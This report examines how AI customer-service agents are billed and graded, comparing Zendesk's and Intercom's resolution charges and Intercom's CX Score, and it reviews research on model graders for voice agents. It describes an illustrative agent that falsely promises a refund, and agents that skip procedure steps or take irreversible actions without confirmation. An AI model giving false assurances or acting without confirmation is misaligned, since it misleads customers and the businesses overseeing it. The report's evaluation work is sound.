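Intercom, a competitor of Zendesk, sells an agent called Fin and charges $0.99 per resolution. Sher's *Fin AI Agent outcomes* defines a resolution as a conversation in which, after Fin's last answer, the customer either indicates that it helped or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom calls the second case an "assumed resolution" and charges full price for it. When Fin works inside another company's helpdesk software, 24 hours of silence from the customer count as a resolution, according to Intercom's *Fin pricing*.

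Intercom tells buyers that they will pay even if a customer is frustrated with Fin's answer and just leaves. It doesn't describe any later check on whether the answer solved the problem. Intercom has an AI score for conversations, called CX Score, but doesn't mention it in its billing rules.

Intercom does not charge the buyer if Fin's last message was a clarifying question and the customer never replied, or if Fin detects frustration and passes the conversation to a person. If the customer later returns to the same conversation for more help, Intercom deducts the charge, even in a later billing period. Zendesk's description of its tiers includes no such deduction for a customer who returns after the 72 hours.

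Intercom's billing rules conflict when a customer asks for a human. Sher says the buyer never pays in that case, but she also describes a setting that makes Fin collect information before handing the customer over. If the customer then stops replying without providing it, Intercom treats the conversation as resolved and charges for it.

In March 2026, Intercom started charging for "outcomes" rather than only resolutions. According to Intercom's *Understanding Fin outcomes*, these include handoffs that the buyer has built into a Procedure, Intercom's name for a set sequence of steps. A buyer can therefore pay Intercom $0.99 for a conversation that an employee finishes, while Zendesk would charge nothing for it. A phone call counts as an outcome as long as the caller asks a question, Fin gives at least one answer from the buyer's help material, and the call ends.

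### Three conversations, two bills

| Conversation | Zendesk | Intercom's Fin |
|---|---|---|
| The customer gives up after a useless answer | Free if the model recognises the failure, otherwise full price | $0.99 |
| The agent promises a refund that never arrives | Probably full price | $0.99, deducted if the customer returns to the same conversation |
| The agent gives a correct answer that the customer dislikes | Depends on what the model considers "satisfactorily resolved" | $0.99, unless Fin hands the customer to a person |

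In the first conversation, a customer asks where her parcel is, and the agent replies with a link to a page on delivery times. She reads it, gives up and closes the window. Intercom charges because she left after an answer. Zendesk's model might detect that the reply didn't address her parcel. But if the page had told her what she needed to know, the text of the conversation would be the same.

In August 2025, Marshall, a vice president at Zendesk, wrote in *Resolution is the only customer service outcome that matters* that Zendesk's buyers never pay for abandoned chats. The company's rule can't guarantee this, because it depends on a model's guess about why the customer stopped writing.

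The second conversation is the headphone case. Intercom counts it as a confirmed resolution because the customer said thanks, and little in it would make Zendesk's model fail it. Zendesk checks after three days of silence, but the agent said the refund would take up to five, so the model has probably passed the conversation by the time the customer notices that no money has arrived. He can get the Fin charge deducted by returning to the same conversation, but Intercom promises no deduction if he phones or starts a new chat.

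Fin's buyer might avoid the charge if the refund was part of a Procedure, because Intercom doesn't charge when a technical error stops a Procedure from finishing. The bill would then depend on what the software did, as in a code check, rather than on what the agent claimed.

Marshall's article also uses a refund example to show what other vendors wrongly count as a resolution. A customer asks about the status of a refund and is told only that refunds take five to seven business days. A model can mark this reply as a failure from the text alone because it is so vague. The headphone agent's false reply is harder to catch because it is specific.

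In the third conversation, a customer wants to return headphones after eight months, and the agent correctly says the limit is thirty days. The customer writes "That's ridiculous" and leaves. He hasn't asked for more help, so Intercom charges unless Fin detects his frustration and hands him over.

It's hard to predict how Zendesk's model would judge this conversation. The customer asked for a refund and didn't get one, but the agent applied the policy correctly and saved an employee the work, which is what the buyer wanted. Zendesk also defines a contained resolution as one where the customer gave no feedback on the answer, and doesn't explain what happens when a customer complains without asking for help. If the model fails the conversation, Zendesk isn't paid for the agent's good work.

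If the headphones were only ten days old and the agent got the date wrong, the conversation could read the same, and the buyer might pay for a wrong refusal under either rule.

### The seller's conflict of interest

Zendesk charges for each conversation its model passes, so it would earn more with a lenient model than with a strict one. Suppose that in one month an agent answers 10,000 customers who then stop replying, and that it has solved 7,000 of their problems. A perfect grader would pass those 7,000, and the buyer would pay $10,500 at $1.50 each.

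A grader with a true-pass rate of 95% and a false-pass rate of 20% would pass 6,650 good conversations and 600 bad ones, and the buyer would pay $10,875. If the false-pass rate were 50%, the bill would rise to $12,225, and the buyer couldn't tell from the invoice that anything was wrong.

Intercom would charge for all 10,000 conversations, but at $0.99 each the bill would be only $9,900, assuming that nobody came back. That is $1.41 per solved problem, compared with $1.55 for Zendesk with the stricter grader. A check like Zendesk's is worth most to a buyer whose agent often fails. If the agent had solved only 4,000 problems, Zendesk would cost $1.88 per solved problem with the same grader, while Intercom would cost $2.48.

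Zendesk responds to the conflict by not charging buyers for conversations that fail any of its checks. In the two checks Marshall describes, fixed rules first confirm that the customer made a genuine request and that the AI agent handled it from start to finish, and then a model reviews the entire conversation. Buyers still pay for failures that the checks miss, and Marshall gives no figure for how many there are.

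In *Zendesk AI Review 2026*, Díaz (2026) reports finding no published accuracy rate for the check and no outside audit of it. Her review comes from Aissist, which sells a competing product and admits that it isn't neutral. Zendesk could answer the criticism by publishing the check's false-pass rate and explaining how it measured that rate.

Forrester's *Zendesk Relate 2026 Showed Why Agentic Customer Service Starts With Knowledge* is more favorable, saying that paying for verified resolutions aligns the commercial model with business outcomes. This is true of the agent, since Zendesk earns more when the agent solves more problems. But Zendesk also earns more when the grader misses failures. There is no public evidence that Zendesk has made its grader lenient, and it has a reason not to, since buyers who feel cheated can leave.

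Some buyers have complained about the counting in comments on Zendesk's *We are excited to launch AI agents and automated resolutions!* (2024). In July 2025, one was close to switching off automatic replies that suggest help articles, because they said the software was marking unsolved tickets as solved and feared that staff would miss a real problem. Another believed that Zendesk had "vastly overcharged" their company but was still waiting for confirmation. A third worried about paying for customers who had abandoned the chat.

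A Zendesk employee replied that a newer email agent would evaluate resolutions better. It would check that the reply was relevant and that the customer hadn't written back for more help. That is a lower standard than solving the problem, since a relevant reply can still be wrong.

All of these complaints predate the May 2026 changes. The complaint about help articles concerned a feature that counted resolutions based on clicks and silence. The comments show what can go wrong but not how often.

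### What a buyer can check and dispute

Buyers can see what they are paying for. In May 2026, Zendesk (2026) added a table to its usage dashboard that lists each resolution with its ticket number and time. The records start on March 4, 2026, and Zendesk keeps them for up to two years. If a buyer switches off tickets for AI conversations, some entries will have no ticket to open. Zendesk also shows an explanation of why the check passed each conversation with its advanced agents.

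The explanation can show that the model misread the conversation, but it probably won't reveal a missing refund if the model saw only the messages. To find one, the buyer has to compare the conversation with its own payment records. Zendesk describes no way for buyers to read the model's instructions or test the model on conversations they know went badly.

A buyer who disagrees with a verdict can dispute it by contacting Zendesk's support team. Zendesk's help page on resolution usage has a short section about this, although Díaz reported finding no documented process. The section gives no deadline, no standard for deciding the dispute and no right to an outside referee. It doesn't promise a refund either, and Zendesk's customer agreement makes charges non-refundable unless the agreement expressly says otherwise. Buyers should ask before signing whether a successful dispute would get them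 a credit.

The dispute section also covers only verdicts on individual tickets. If a buyer checks a random 200 of its 5,000 verified resolutions and finds 16 unsolved problems, the best estimate is about 400 unsolved problems in total. Under Zendesk's published procedure, the buyer can challenge the 16 but has no way to claim for the rest of the estimated 400.

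## Intercom: an AI score in place of customer surveys

A billing check only has to decide whether a conversation counts as solved. Companies also want to know how good their service is, so they usually ask customers to fill out a short survey after the conversation. The share of good ratings is called CSAT, for customer satisfaction. Intercom sells a replacement called the CX Score (customer experience score), for which an AI reads the conversation and rates it in the customer's place.

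Intercom renamed itself Fin in 2026, after its agent, and Salesforce agreed to buy it for $3.6 billion, according to ITPro's *Salesforce buys Fin for $3.6bn*. Here "Intercom" still means the company and "Fin" means the agent.

### How the score works

The model looks for six kinds of evidence, which Intercom calls reasons. Sher explains in *Understand customer experience at scale with the CX Score* that two of them concern the quality of the answers, one for Fin and one for human staff. A good answer is clear and accurate and resolves the issue. The other four are the customer's effort, strong emotion, comments on the product or service, and comments on company policy.

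The model assesses each reason separately and marks it neutral unless the conversation contains a clear signal. It then gives an overall rating from 1 to 5 based on the reasons that aren't neutral. The reasons have no fixed weights, so a manager can't recalculate a rating from them, but the software lists the reasons for each rating and adds a short explanation. The main figure on the dashboard is the percentage of rated conversations that got a 4 or 5.

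Intercom scores its AI agent, Fin, and human staff the same way, and shows separate results for conversations handled by Fin, by staff, and by both. It excludes phone calls, spam, open conversations, and those with too little evidence. Sher adds that each side must have replied at least twice and that the customer must have started the conversation. A newer version of the article, Fin's *Understand customer experience at scale with the CX Score*, omits those two conditions.

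It isn't clear how close this is to self-grading. Sher says the score uses Intercom's own technology together with language models from other companies, which she doesn't name. ITPro reports that Fin uses Intercom's own model, Apex. The grader could therefore rely largely on outside models, but Intercom, like Zendesk, still both sells the agent and runs the grader.

Intercom's terms forbid companies from using the score to evaluate individual employees, because that might count as a high-risk use under the EU's AI Act. But the help article that mentions this restriction also explains how to filter the score by employee.

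### The case against surveys

Fin's *Why an AI-driven Customer Experience Score will replace human-surveyed CSAT* argues that surveys reach too few customers and that those who answer aren't representative. Intercom reports that, among companies that use its survey, only 39% of conversations lead to one and customers answer 21% of those, so about 8% of conversations get a rating. Coverage was also low in a four-week experiment at Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce company, described in *Generative AI in Action* (2026). Human staff handled about 2.56 million chats, and customers rated about 390,000 of them, or roughly 15%.

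Response bias is a bigger problem than low coverage. It arises when satisfied and dissatisfied customers aren't equally likely to answer, and it can make the average wrong. Low coverage alone wouldn't do that, since even a small random sample gives a good estimate of the whole.

Suppose 800 of 1,000 customers are satisfied. If 10% of the satisfied customers and 5% of the dissatisfied ones answer the survey, the company gets 80 good ratings and 10 bad ones, and its CSAT is 89%. If 20% of the dissatisfied customers answer instead, it gets 40 bad ratings, and its CSAT is 67%. The true figure is 80% in both cases, and sending more surveys wouldn't correct either error.

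Intercom reports evidence of the first kind of bias. Among conversations that only staff handled, those with a survey rating had a CX Score 13% higher than those without one. Intercom concludes that people with good experiences are more likely to respond.

That may be right, but the gap could have other causes. The conversations without a rating include all those where the customer never got a survey, so part of the gap may come from how companies choose which conversations to survey. Intercom also uses the CX Score to decide which conversations went well. If the model gives higher scores when customers are chatty and appreciative, and those customers are also more likely to fill in surveys, the same gap could appear even if the silent customers were just as satisfied. Intercom's help article describes a different bias, in which surveys attract people with extreme opinions on both sides,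 which could push the average in either direction.

### The comparison at 53 companies

Intercom then compared survey results with the CX Score at 53 companies that use its software. It used an earlier version of the score, based on whether the problem was solved, the customer's mood and the quality of service. For both measures, Intercom calculated the share of conversations rated 4 or 5.

The CX Score was 10% lower than the survey result when staff handled the whole conversation, and higher than the survey result when Fin did. Both patterns held at almost all of the companies.

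Both differences favor Intercom, since the score makes human staff look worse than the surveys did and Fin look better. The score also rated Fin above human staff, but Intercom calls this comparison unreliable because staff get harder questions and more frustrated customers.

Intercom attributes the lower score for staff to response bias. It found no such bias in conversations with Fin, and suggests instead that people rate bots too harshly. It cites an experiment in which participants were less satisfied with a chatbot than with a human, whether the service turned out well or badly, because they perceived less empathy.

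A lenient grader would produce the same gap. The model might score Fin's answers highly because they are fluent and polite, or it might miss their errors. The comparison can't separate these explanations because it includes only two ratings of each kind of conversation and no independent record of what happened afterwards.

Intercom could test part of this by giving the model the same transcripts twice, naming Fin as the author of the replies the first time and an employee the second. If the ratings changed, the label would be influencing the grader, but even if they stayed the same, the model might still give higher ratings to Fin's style of writing. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues ran a similar test on models by changing the names of human representatives.

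### Three things a score can measure

Surveys and graders will inevitably disagree sometimes, because "how did it go?" can be about how the customer felt, whether the problem was solved or whether the agent followed the rules. The answers can differ widely in refund conversations like those in the earlier sections.

| Conversation | How the customer felt at the end | Was the problem solved? | Did the agent follow the refund policy? |
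|---|---|---|---|
| The agent promises a valid refund that never arrives | Pleased | No | Yes, but it made a false promise |
| The agent refuses a refund after eight months | Annoyed | No | Yes |
| The agent grants a refund after eight months | Pleased | Yes | No |

A survey measures the first of these. Checking the second requires the payment records, and checking the third requires the policy and the order date.

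The CX Score combines the first two but barely measures the third. Its "policy feedback" reason records whether the customer praised or criticised the company's policy. An agent that correctly refuses a late refund could therefore get a low rating because the customer was angry about the rule, while an agent that breaks the rule could get a 5.

This is reasonable for a measure of customer experience. Intercom's *More context, more confidence* (2025) says that the score deliberately includes things outside the support team's control. But a manager who assumes a low score means the agent performed badly might try to fix an agent that was doing its job.

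### When the survey and the score disagree

When a customer and the model score a conversation differently, the two scores alone don't show why. If the customer gives it 2 out of 5 and the model gives it 5, the model may have missed an obvious mistake. The customer may also know something that isn't in the transcript, such as that she had already phoned twice about the same problem. She may be rating the product or the whole company, or she may have received a good answer but dislike talking to software.

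The last possibility has some support. *When customers know it's AI* argues that customers often lose trust when they learn that an AI wrote an apology or expression of concern that had moved them. A survey would then record their reaction to the AI as well as to the service.

Intercom treats the harsher ratings as a bias to remove, which makes sense only if the company wants to know whether Fin's answers are accurate. A company worried about losing customers should take a general dislike of bots into account, because it can lead customers to leave.

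Agreement between the survey and the score also doesn't prove that the score is right. In the headphone case, the customer would probably give a good rating in a survey at the end of the chat. According to Intercom's *When a conversation receives a CX Score rating*, the score usually arrives two to three hours after the conversation closes, which is days before anyone would expect the refund. Both ratings could therefore be a 5 even if the problem wasn't solved.

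The company needs a third piece of evidence, such as the payment record or a later complaint about the same order, but only for a sample of conversations. A random sample of conversations where the survey and the score disagree would show which is wrong more often, and a sample where they agree would show how many problems both miss.

### How closely the score matches human reviewers

Intercom itself compared the score with the judgment of support professionals. For the earlier version, experienced staff rated 2,000 conversations by hand, and Intercom reports an F-score of 0.8.

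An F-score, or F1, combines two rates. If the task is to find bad conversations, precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are bad, and recall is the share of bad conversations that the model flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A model with 80% precision and 80% recall has an F1 of 0.8, but so does a model with 100% precision and 67% recall, which never flags a good conversation but misses a third of the bad ones.

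The result also depends on whether the model has to find good conversations or bad ones. If 80% of conversations are good and the task is to find those, a grader that passes everything has 80% precision and 100% recall. Its F1 is 0.89, higher than Intercom's 0.8, even though it never catches a failure. Intercom didn't say which kind of conversation its score referred to, so the score is very weak evidence of how well its model works.

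Intercom's *CX Score* (2026) describes a better test for the current version. Support professionals reviewed thousands of real conversations in several languages, with two reviewers per conversation where possible and a procedure for settling disagreements. Intercom measured precision and recall on negative experiences and required an F1 above 0.8. It also ran the old and new versions side by side on live conversations before release.

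Even so, Intercom published the pass mark but not the results, and gave no separate figures for Fin and for human staff. The lack of separate figures is the most important gap, because a grader could reach 0.8 overall while being too lenient with Fin and too strict with staff. The labels also came from people who read the conversations, not from the customers, so a high F1 would show that the model rates like an experienced reviewer, who may also misjudge how a customer felt.

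The score doesn't need to be very accurate when it's used to pick conversations for a person to read, because a false alarm wastes only a few minutes. Franka, a director of customer support at Intercom, says it helped her team find conversations they would never have spotted, including one in which a customer asked why the company was ignoring them. For this kind of review, Intercom offers a list of conversations that Fin supposedly resolved but that got a negative score.

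### A new version changes the results

In late 2025, Intercom replaced the earlier three-part score with the six reasons and began rating more short conversations. It warned companies that their scores might shift even though their service hadn't changed.

In the forum thread *Improvements to CX score calculation* (2026), one user reported that their company's average had fallen from 91.7% to about 65% after the change. The user found that conversations in which the customer left without replying now got a 3, which doesn't count as positive. The user thought many of those customers had left because they had got their answer.

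After talking to an Intercom representative, the user later wrote that a 3 used to count as positive, but Intercom described the earlier score as counting only 4s and 5s. The cut-off can change the score a lot. If 65 out of 100 conversations get a 4 or 5 and another 27 get a 3, the company's score is 65% if only 4s and 5s count and 92% if 3s count too.

The CX Score also conflicts with Intercom's billing, which counts a conversation as an assumed resolution when the customer leaves silently after Fin's answer. If the forum user is right, the score can rate the same conversation as neutral. The neutral rating is easier to defend, because silence is weak evidence of success, but a company that sees both the score and the invoice needs to know that they follow different rules.

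A company that still surveyed its customers during the change could have checked whether their ratings fell too. A company that had stopped surveying them would have had to take Intercom's word that the service was the same.

### Measuring improvement with the same predictions

An experiment by Abdulhalim, Kim, Ofek, Shalev and Tron, published online by the *International Journal of Research in Marketing* in September 2026, shows how a score can become unreliable as evidence of improvement even when no model grades its own work. Nordqvist (2026) describes the design and results in *AI feedback helped some customer service agents in a workplace study*.

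The researchers worked with human support staff at a US software company. They built a model that predicts a customer's satisfaction rating from a call's transcript and features such as its length, speaking patterns and number of interruptions. One group of staff received the company's usual coaching. Others could also open a dashboard with daily feedback based on the predictions, and some of them saw their team's average next to their own result.

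Offering the dashboard had limited effects overall. Performance improved among staff who chose to open it, but less when it compared them with colleagues. People who look at their feedback may already be keener to improve, so this doesn't show that making everyone look would help.

The researchers measured performance with the model's predicted ratings, the same kind of prediction that the staff had been using as feedback. An improvement could therefore have two sources:

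change in predicted rating = change in actual satisfaction + change in the model's error

Suppose the model has learned that calls with many interruptions tend to get poor ratings. An employee notices that her predicted rating rises when she interrupts less, so she stops interrupting. Her customers will be happier if the interruptions were annoying them, but if the interruptions were mostly a sign of difficult calls, the prediction may rise while her customers feel the same. Nobody can tell from the predicted ratings alone which of these happened.

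The improvement may still have been real. The limited overall effect doesn't suggest that staff had learned to manipulate the predictions on a large scale. Three of the researchers were current or former employees of the company, which also reviewed and authorised the use of its material, but the circularity would exist even if all the researchers had been outsiders.

It would also remain if the company switched to another developer's model and used it for both jobs. Researchers can avoid it by measuring the result with something the staff weren't using as feedback, such as customers' own ratings or the number who call back about the same problem. Response bias matters less for comparing the two groups than for measuring the level of satisfaction, because much of it cancels out if the same kinds of customers answer surveys in both.

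Intercom says that some companies have already replaced CSAT entirely with the CX Score. If they use the score to coach their staff or adjust Fin, and then use it to measure the improvement, they will have the same problem, with no customer ratings to check the result.

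## Voice agents: model graders compared with human raters

Several research teams had people and models grade the same conversations and, unlike Intercom, published their results in 2026. Most studied voice agents, which are harder to grade than chat agents.

Many voice agents work in stages. A speech recogniser turns the caller's words into text, a language model selects the actions and reply, and a synthesiser reads the reply aloud. If the recogniser gets one digit of an order number wrong, the agent may look up someone else's order. A grader that reads the transcript may miss the error because the transcript contains the same wrong digit. The transcript also doesn't show whether the agent's voice was distorted, so a model grader needs audio input to check that.

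### Retail and telecom calls

*MM-tau-p²* (Purwar and Choudhary, 2026), from the customer-service software company Sprinklr, defines 12 measures for grading voice agents. A companion study in August 2026 compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with three human annotators on ten of these measures, using retail and telecom conversations. Both models are well behind current models.

The table shows one annotator's scores next to the models'. Each score is an average over three setups, in which the agent knew nothing about the caller, received a description of the caller, or inferred one during the call.

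| Measure | Better when | Telecom: person / GPT-4.1 / GPT-5 | Retail: person / GPT-4.1 / GPT-5 | Models compared with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irreversible actions the caller confirmed first | High | 0.99 / 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.69 / 0.51 / 0.43 | Harsher |
| Confirmation requested when required | High | 0.86 / 0.19 / 0.20 | 0.59 / 0.47 / 0.40 | Harsher |
| Key details correct, such as order numbers | High | 0.84 / 0.48 / 0.49 | 0.47 / 0.38 / 0.44 | Harsher |
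| Errors the agent recovered from | High | 0.28 / 0.26 / 0.14 | 0.27 / 0.05 / 0.08 | Harsher |
| Times the caller had to repeat or correct something | Low | 0.22 / 0.44 / 0.43 | 0.22 / 0.48 / 0.45 | Harsher |
| Share of clarifying questions that were necessary | High | 0.42 / 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.44 / 0.78 / 0.38 | Harsher, except GPT-4.1 in retail |
| Share of necessary clarifying questions asked | High | 1.00 / 0.93 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.97 / 0.99 | Close in telecom, more lenient in retail |
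| Efficient use of turns | High | 0.88 / 0.96 / 0.99 | 0.82 / 0.98 / 0.99 | Slightly more lenient |
| Goal reached despite a speech-recognition error | High | 0.05 / 0.27 / 0.32 | 0.24 / 0.51 / 0.46 | More lenient |
| Turns needed to recover from an error | Low | 1.67 / 0.42 / 0.93 | 2.51 / 1.88 / 2.02 | More lenient |

The biggest gaps are in the first two rows, which measure safety. In telecom, the annotator found that the agent got the caller's confirmation before 99% of irreversible actions, such as cancelling a plan. GPT-5 found 19%. If the annotator was right, a company that used GPT-5 to flag unconfirmed actions would get about 80 false alarms for every 100 irreversible actions.

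In the companion study, people graded safety more leniently than the models did. The study describes people as stricter, but they gave higher scores, and by its own definitions a high score means that the agent behaved safely.

The models may have misgraded calls that the agent passed to a human employee. When a caller's SIM card is locked, handing over the call is the safe choice, but a model can grade it as a failure to finish the task. This explanation is plausible but untested.

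The models rated recovery from errors higher than the annotator did. After a speech-recognition error in telecom, the annotator judged that the agent reached the caller's goal 5% of the time, compared with 32% in GPT-5's grading. Both models also counted fewer than one turn per recovery in telecom on average, although a recovery takes at least one turn by definition. A company would therefore need to correct each measure separately instead of marking all the graders' scores up or down.

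### One annotator as the yardstick

The companion study expresses each gap as the ratio of the human score to the model's score. The human score is always the first annotator's, not the mean of all three.

The differences between annotators hardly matter for safety in telecom. In the setup where the agent inferred a description of the caller, the three annotators' scores for confirming irreversible actions were 1.00, 0.79 and 0.83. The models' scores were far below all three, between about 0.15 and 0.25. Using the annotators' mean, 0.87, instead of 1.00 would make the ratios of human to model scores 13% smaller.

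It matters much more for recovery. In the telecom setup with a supplied description, the three annotators averaged 1.3, 4.9 and 2.0 turns per recovery. Using the mean of these figures, 2.7, would double the ratios.

In retail, whether GPT-4.1 grades more harshly or more leniently than a human can depend on the annotator. For requesting confirmation when required, the first annotator's score in one setup was 0.52 and the second's was 0.44. GPT-4.1's score was 0.49, harsher than the first annotator's and more lenient than the second's.

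Using a different annotator can change which of the two models looks closer to human raters, but not which gave the higher score, because both are compared with the same human score.

Two other problems cast doubt on the human scores. The third annotator's retail scores are identical in all three setups on every measure, so they can't confirm any difference between the setups. Some annotators' scores for the share of necessary questions the agent asked are as high as 1.13, though the maximum possible is 1.

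The comparison also covers only averages, so a person and a model could both mark 80% of key details correct while disagreeing about which ones. The close match on necessary clarifying questions is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the models would find the calls where the agent failed to ask.

Across the ten measures, GPT-4.1's retail scores correlate at 0.91 with the annotator's. The companion study takes this as a sign that the scores mainly need rescaling. But much of the correlation comes from one measure, the number of turns needed to recover, which is around 2 while all the others are below 1. Without that measure, the correlation in the table is about 0.70.

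### Graders that listen

Salesforce uses Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to grade calls handled by one of its voice agents. The model receives the audio recording, with the agent and caller on separate channels. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (Sayyad, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the model could replace human raters. LALM stands for large audio language model, and a full-duplex agent can listen and speak at the same time.

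Three raters contracted by Salesforce scored 209 recordings on eight qualities, each from 1 to 5. The recordings included 152 ordinary conversations and 57 copies that the researchers had deliberately damaged. The raters didn't know which were which. Before starting, they scored five practice calls and met to discuss their disagreements.

On five of the eight qualities, Gemini agreed with the raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, as Sayyad and colleagues conclude, but the raters hardly agreed at all. The first two columns below give average correlations. The last two give the share of recordings that Gemini, and then an imaginary grader that gives every recording a 5, scored within one point of the raters' average. The imaginary grader's figures follow from the number of recordings that the raters scored at least 4 on average.

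| Quality | Raters with each other | Gemini with raters | Gemini within one point | Always 5, within one point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handling of accents | 0.08 | 0.04 | 92.3% | 97.1% |
| Clarity of speech | 0.01 | 0.08 | 90.9% | 88.5% |
| Audio clarity | 0.47 | 0.25 | 89.0% | 87.1% |
| Natural delivery | 0.11 | 0.08 | 67.5% | 59.8% |
| Pronunciation of names and numbers | 0.09 | 0.13 | 66.5% | 91.4% |
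| Audio quality during interruptions | 0.25 | 0.11 | 60.3% | 26.8% |
| Adapting to the caller's pace | 0.17 | 0.10 | 48.8% | 66.5% |
| Overall fidelity | 0.11 | −0.01 | 43.5% | 84.2% |

The imaginary grader, which always gives a 5, beats Gemini on four of the eight qualities. On the pronunciation of names and numbers, it is ahead by about 25 percentage points. Gemini is far better only on audio quality during interruptions, where the raters' scores varied more.

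The raters also used the scale differently, despite their practice session. One gave an average of 3.66 for audio clarity and another gave 4.78.

The newer Gemini 3.5 Flash did better, with scores within one point of the raters' average on at least 69% of recordings for every quality. For interruptions, its correlation with the raters was 0.40, compared with only 0.25 among the raters themselves. These results are better evidence for audio graders than those for the model Salesforce was using.

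Salesforce has a reason to want the model to work. Sayyad and colleagues estimate that having three people rate 100 calls takes about 35 hours of labour, while the model can do it for a few dollars.

### Damaged recordings

To test the graders on known faults, Sayyad and colleagues made six damaged copies of each of ten good recordings, with one change per copy. They clipped the loudest parts of the agent's voice, inserted a short silence, added background noise, removed a fraction of a second of speech, lowered the sound resolution, or replaced a vowel. A grader caught the damage if it scored the copy at least one point lower than the original. The human score was the average of the three raters' scores.

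Eight of the ten originals had complete human ratings. When the researchers clipped the agent's voice, the raters lowered their scores for audio clarity on all eight recordings, and Gemini did so on none. Gemini instead lowered its scores for natural delivery and overall fidelity on four of the eight, which the raters never did. It may have detected the distortion but scored it as a fault in how the agent spoke.

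The human raters and Gemini both marked down audio clarity for background noise in all eight recordings. The raters also lowered their scores for the pronunciation of names and numbers every time, while Gemini never did. The raters were applying the rubric correctly, because it covers whether names come across clearly as well as how the agent pronounces them. When the researchers lowered the sound resolution, the raters marked down audio clarity on five of seven recordings and Gemini on none.

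Human raters also missed much of the damage. For the inserted silence, the missing speech and the replaced vowel, their average score fell by a point on at most one of the eight recordings, whatever the quality. Gemini's scores fell more often, but not necessarily because it detected the damage. It gives a single whole-number score that can change between runs, while the average of three people's scores is steadier. Having Gemini score the undamaged recordings twice would show how often its score drops by chance.

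Six kinds of damage and eight qualities make 48 comparisons, each with only seven or eight recordings. Only two differences remain when Sayyad and colleagues compare the graders recording by recording. People did better than the model graders at judging audio clarity in clipped recordings and pronunciation in noisy ones. Because clipping is easy to find in the sound file, they suggest using a simple program to detect it and send those calls to a person.

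### Putting graders on one scale

Changing the model behind a grader can change the scores even if the new model ranks the calls in much the same way. For audio clarity, Gemini 3.5 Flash gave the 209 recordings an average of 4.14, close to the raters' 4.33, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave them 2.81. The two models' correlations with the raters were almost the same, at 0.21 for Flash and 0.20 for Pro. A manager who switched models without checking might mistake the lower scores for a drop in audio quality.

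Züfle, Schmidtová and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations*, propose a remedy. A new grader first scores a fixed set of 32 conversations, called anchors, for which human scores already exist. A formula then converts all of its later scores:

t(c) = θ₀ + θ₁c

Here c is the grader's original score, t(c) is the converted one, and θ₁ must be positive. The simplest way to choose θ₀ and θ₁ is to give the converted anchor scores the same mean and standard deviation as the human ones. The formula then becomes:

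t(c) = μₕ + (σₕ / σₘ)(c − μₘ)

Here μₕ and σₕ are the mean and standard deviation of the human scores, and μₘ and σₘ are those of the model's scores. The human scores for the anchors have a mean of 0.785 and a standard deviation of 0.094, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a new model scores the anchors on a scale from 0 to 10, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If it later gives a conversation 7.5, which is one standard deviation above its mean, the converted score is 0.785 + 0.094, or about 0.88.

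The anchors come from CANDOR, a collection of 1,656 recorded conversations between strangers who had to talk for at least 25 minutes. The human scores are based on the participants' answers to a survey about the conversation afterwards.

Züfle and colleagues tested the conversion by measuring the Wasserstein distance between the models' scores and people's scores, which is the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. On conversations outside the anchor set, the simple formula reduced this distance by about 30%. Choosing θ₀ and θ₁ to directly minimise the distance reduced it by about 40%. Using 128 anchors instead of 32 made little difference when the researchers chose the anchors carefully.

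### What transferred to service calls

The researchers then tested the formula on 200 calls in which a person booked flights for two people or rescheduled one passenger. The calls covered 40 tasks, each handled once by a human agent and once by each of four AI systems, from Google, xAI, OpenAI and Inworld. Human raters compared pairs of calls for the same task and chose which agent did the job better and which sounded more human.

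The shared scale worked well on the service calls, although none of them had been used to develop either version of the conversion. The simple formula reduced the average distance between the models' scores for overall success from 1.44 to 0.29, and the other version reduced it to 0.19.

The models were still bad at telling which call had gone better. An individual rater agreed with the others 84.2% of the time on which agent did the job better. A rule that always picks the shorter call was right 65.0% of the time, and no model beat it, even with the best prompt found for that model. One model that listened to the recordings was right only 38.4% of the time, worse than guessing. The best model was right 67.2% of the time about which agent sounded more human, compared with 86.7% for people.

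This kind of calibration can't solve the problem. Because θ₁ is positive, the formula never changes the order of a model's scores, so a model that scores the worse call higher will still do so after calibration. Two graders that gave random scores could be made to match in the same way. The human raters only compared pairs of service calls, so there are no human scores to check the converted scores against.

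The two kinds of conversation also differ in that longer ones were usually more successful among the strangers and less successful among the service calls. This is probably because strangers who talk for an hour are enjoying themselves, while a customer who needs an hour to change a flight is not.

All four models were fairly small models that anyone can download, and the strongest current models might do better. For now, a company can use the anchors to keep its scores from jumping when it changes graders, but the scores won't mean much unless the anchors come from its own service calls.

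### Skipped steps and wrong procedures

An agent can also handle a call badly without saying anything false. For example, it might ask a caller for her name and then announce that her apartment viewing is booked, without asking which apartment she wants to see. In *DIALFORK*, Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026) built a large test for errors like this, which they call procedural hallucinations. The test uses text conversations, but the same errors can occur on the phone.

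The researchers started with 2,134 simulated conversations in which the agent followed its instructions. They then replayed each conversation and, at one of four points, gave the agent a new instruction that caused it to make errors. The agent might follow the procedure for a different task, skip or repeat steps, pursue another goal, or add an annoying habit such as confirming every detail. This produced over 34,000 faulty conversations with a known starting point for each error.

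Thirty volunteers read 428 of the conversations alongside the correct procedure. They first rated how well the agent had followed the procedure, without knowing whether anything was wrong. Then they read a description of a possible fault and decided whether it was there. They confirmed real faults 91% of the time and confirmed invented ones in 8% of the correct conversations. They located the start of the fault to within one agent turn in 77% of the cases they confirmed.

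Burdisso and colleagues asked models to find the faults without any such description, once given only the conversation and once given the procedure as well.

| Model | False-pass rate: without / with procedure | True-pass rate: without / with procedure | Average error in locating the fault, in turns: without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 19.4% / 6.1% | 81.6% / 78.9% | 4.5 / 1.8 |
| Gemma4-31B | 26.7% / 7.0% | 90.2% / 69.5% | 5.9 / 2.1 |
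| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.6% / 3.1% | 80.0% / 18.4% | 6.5 / 2.6 |

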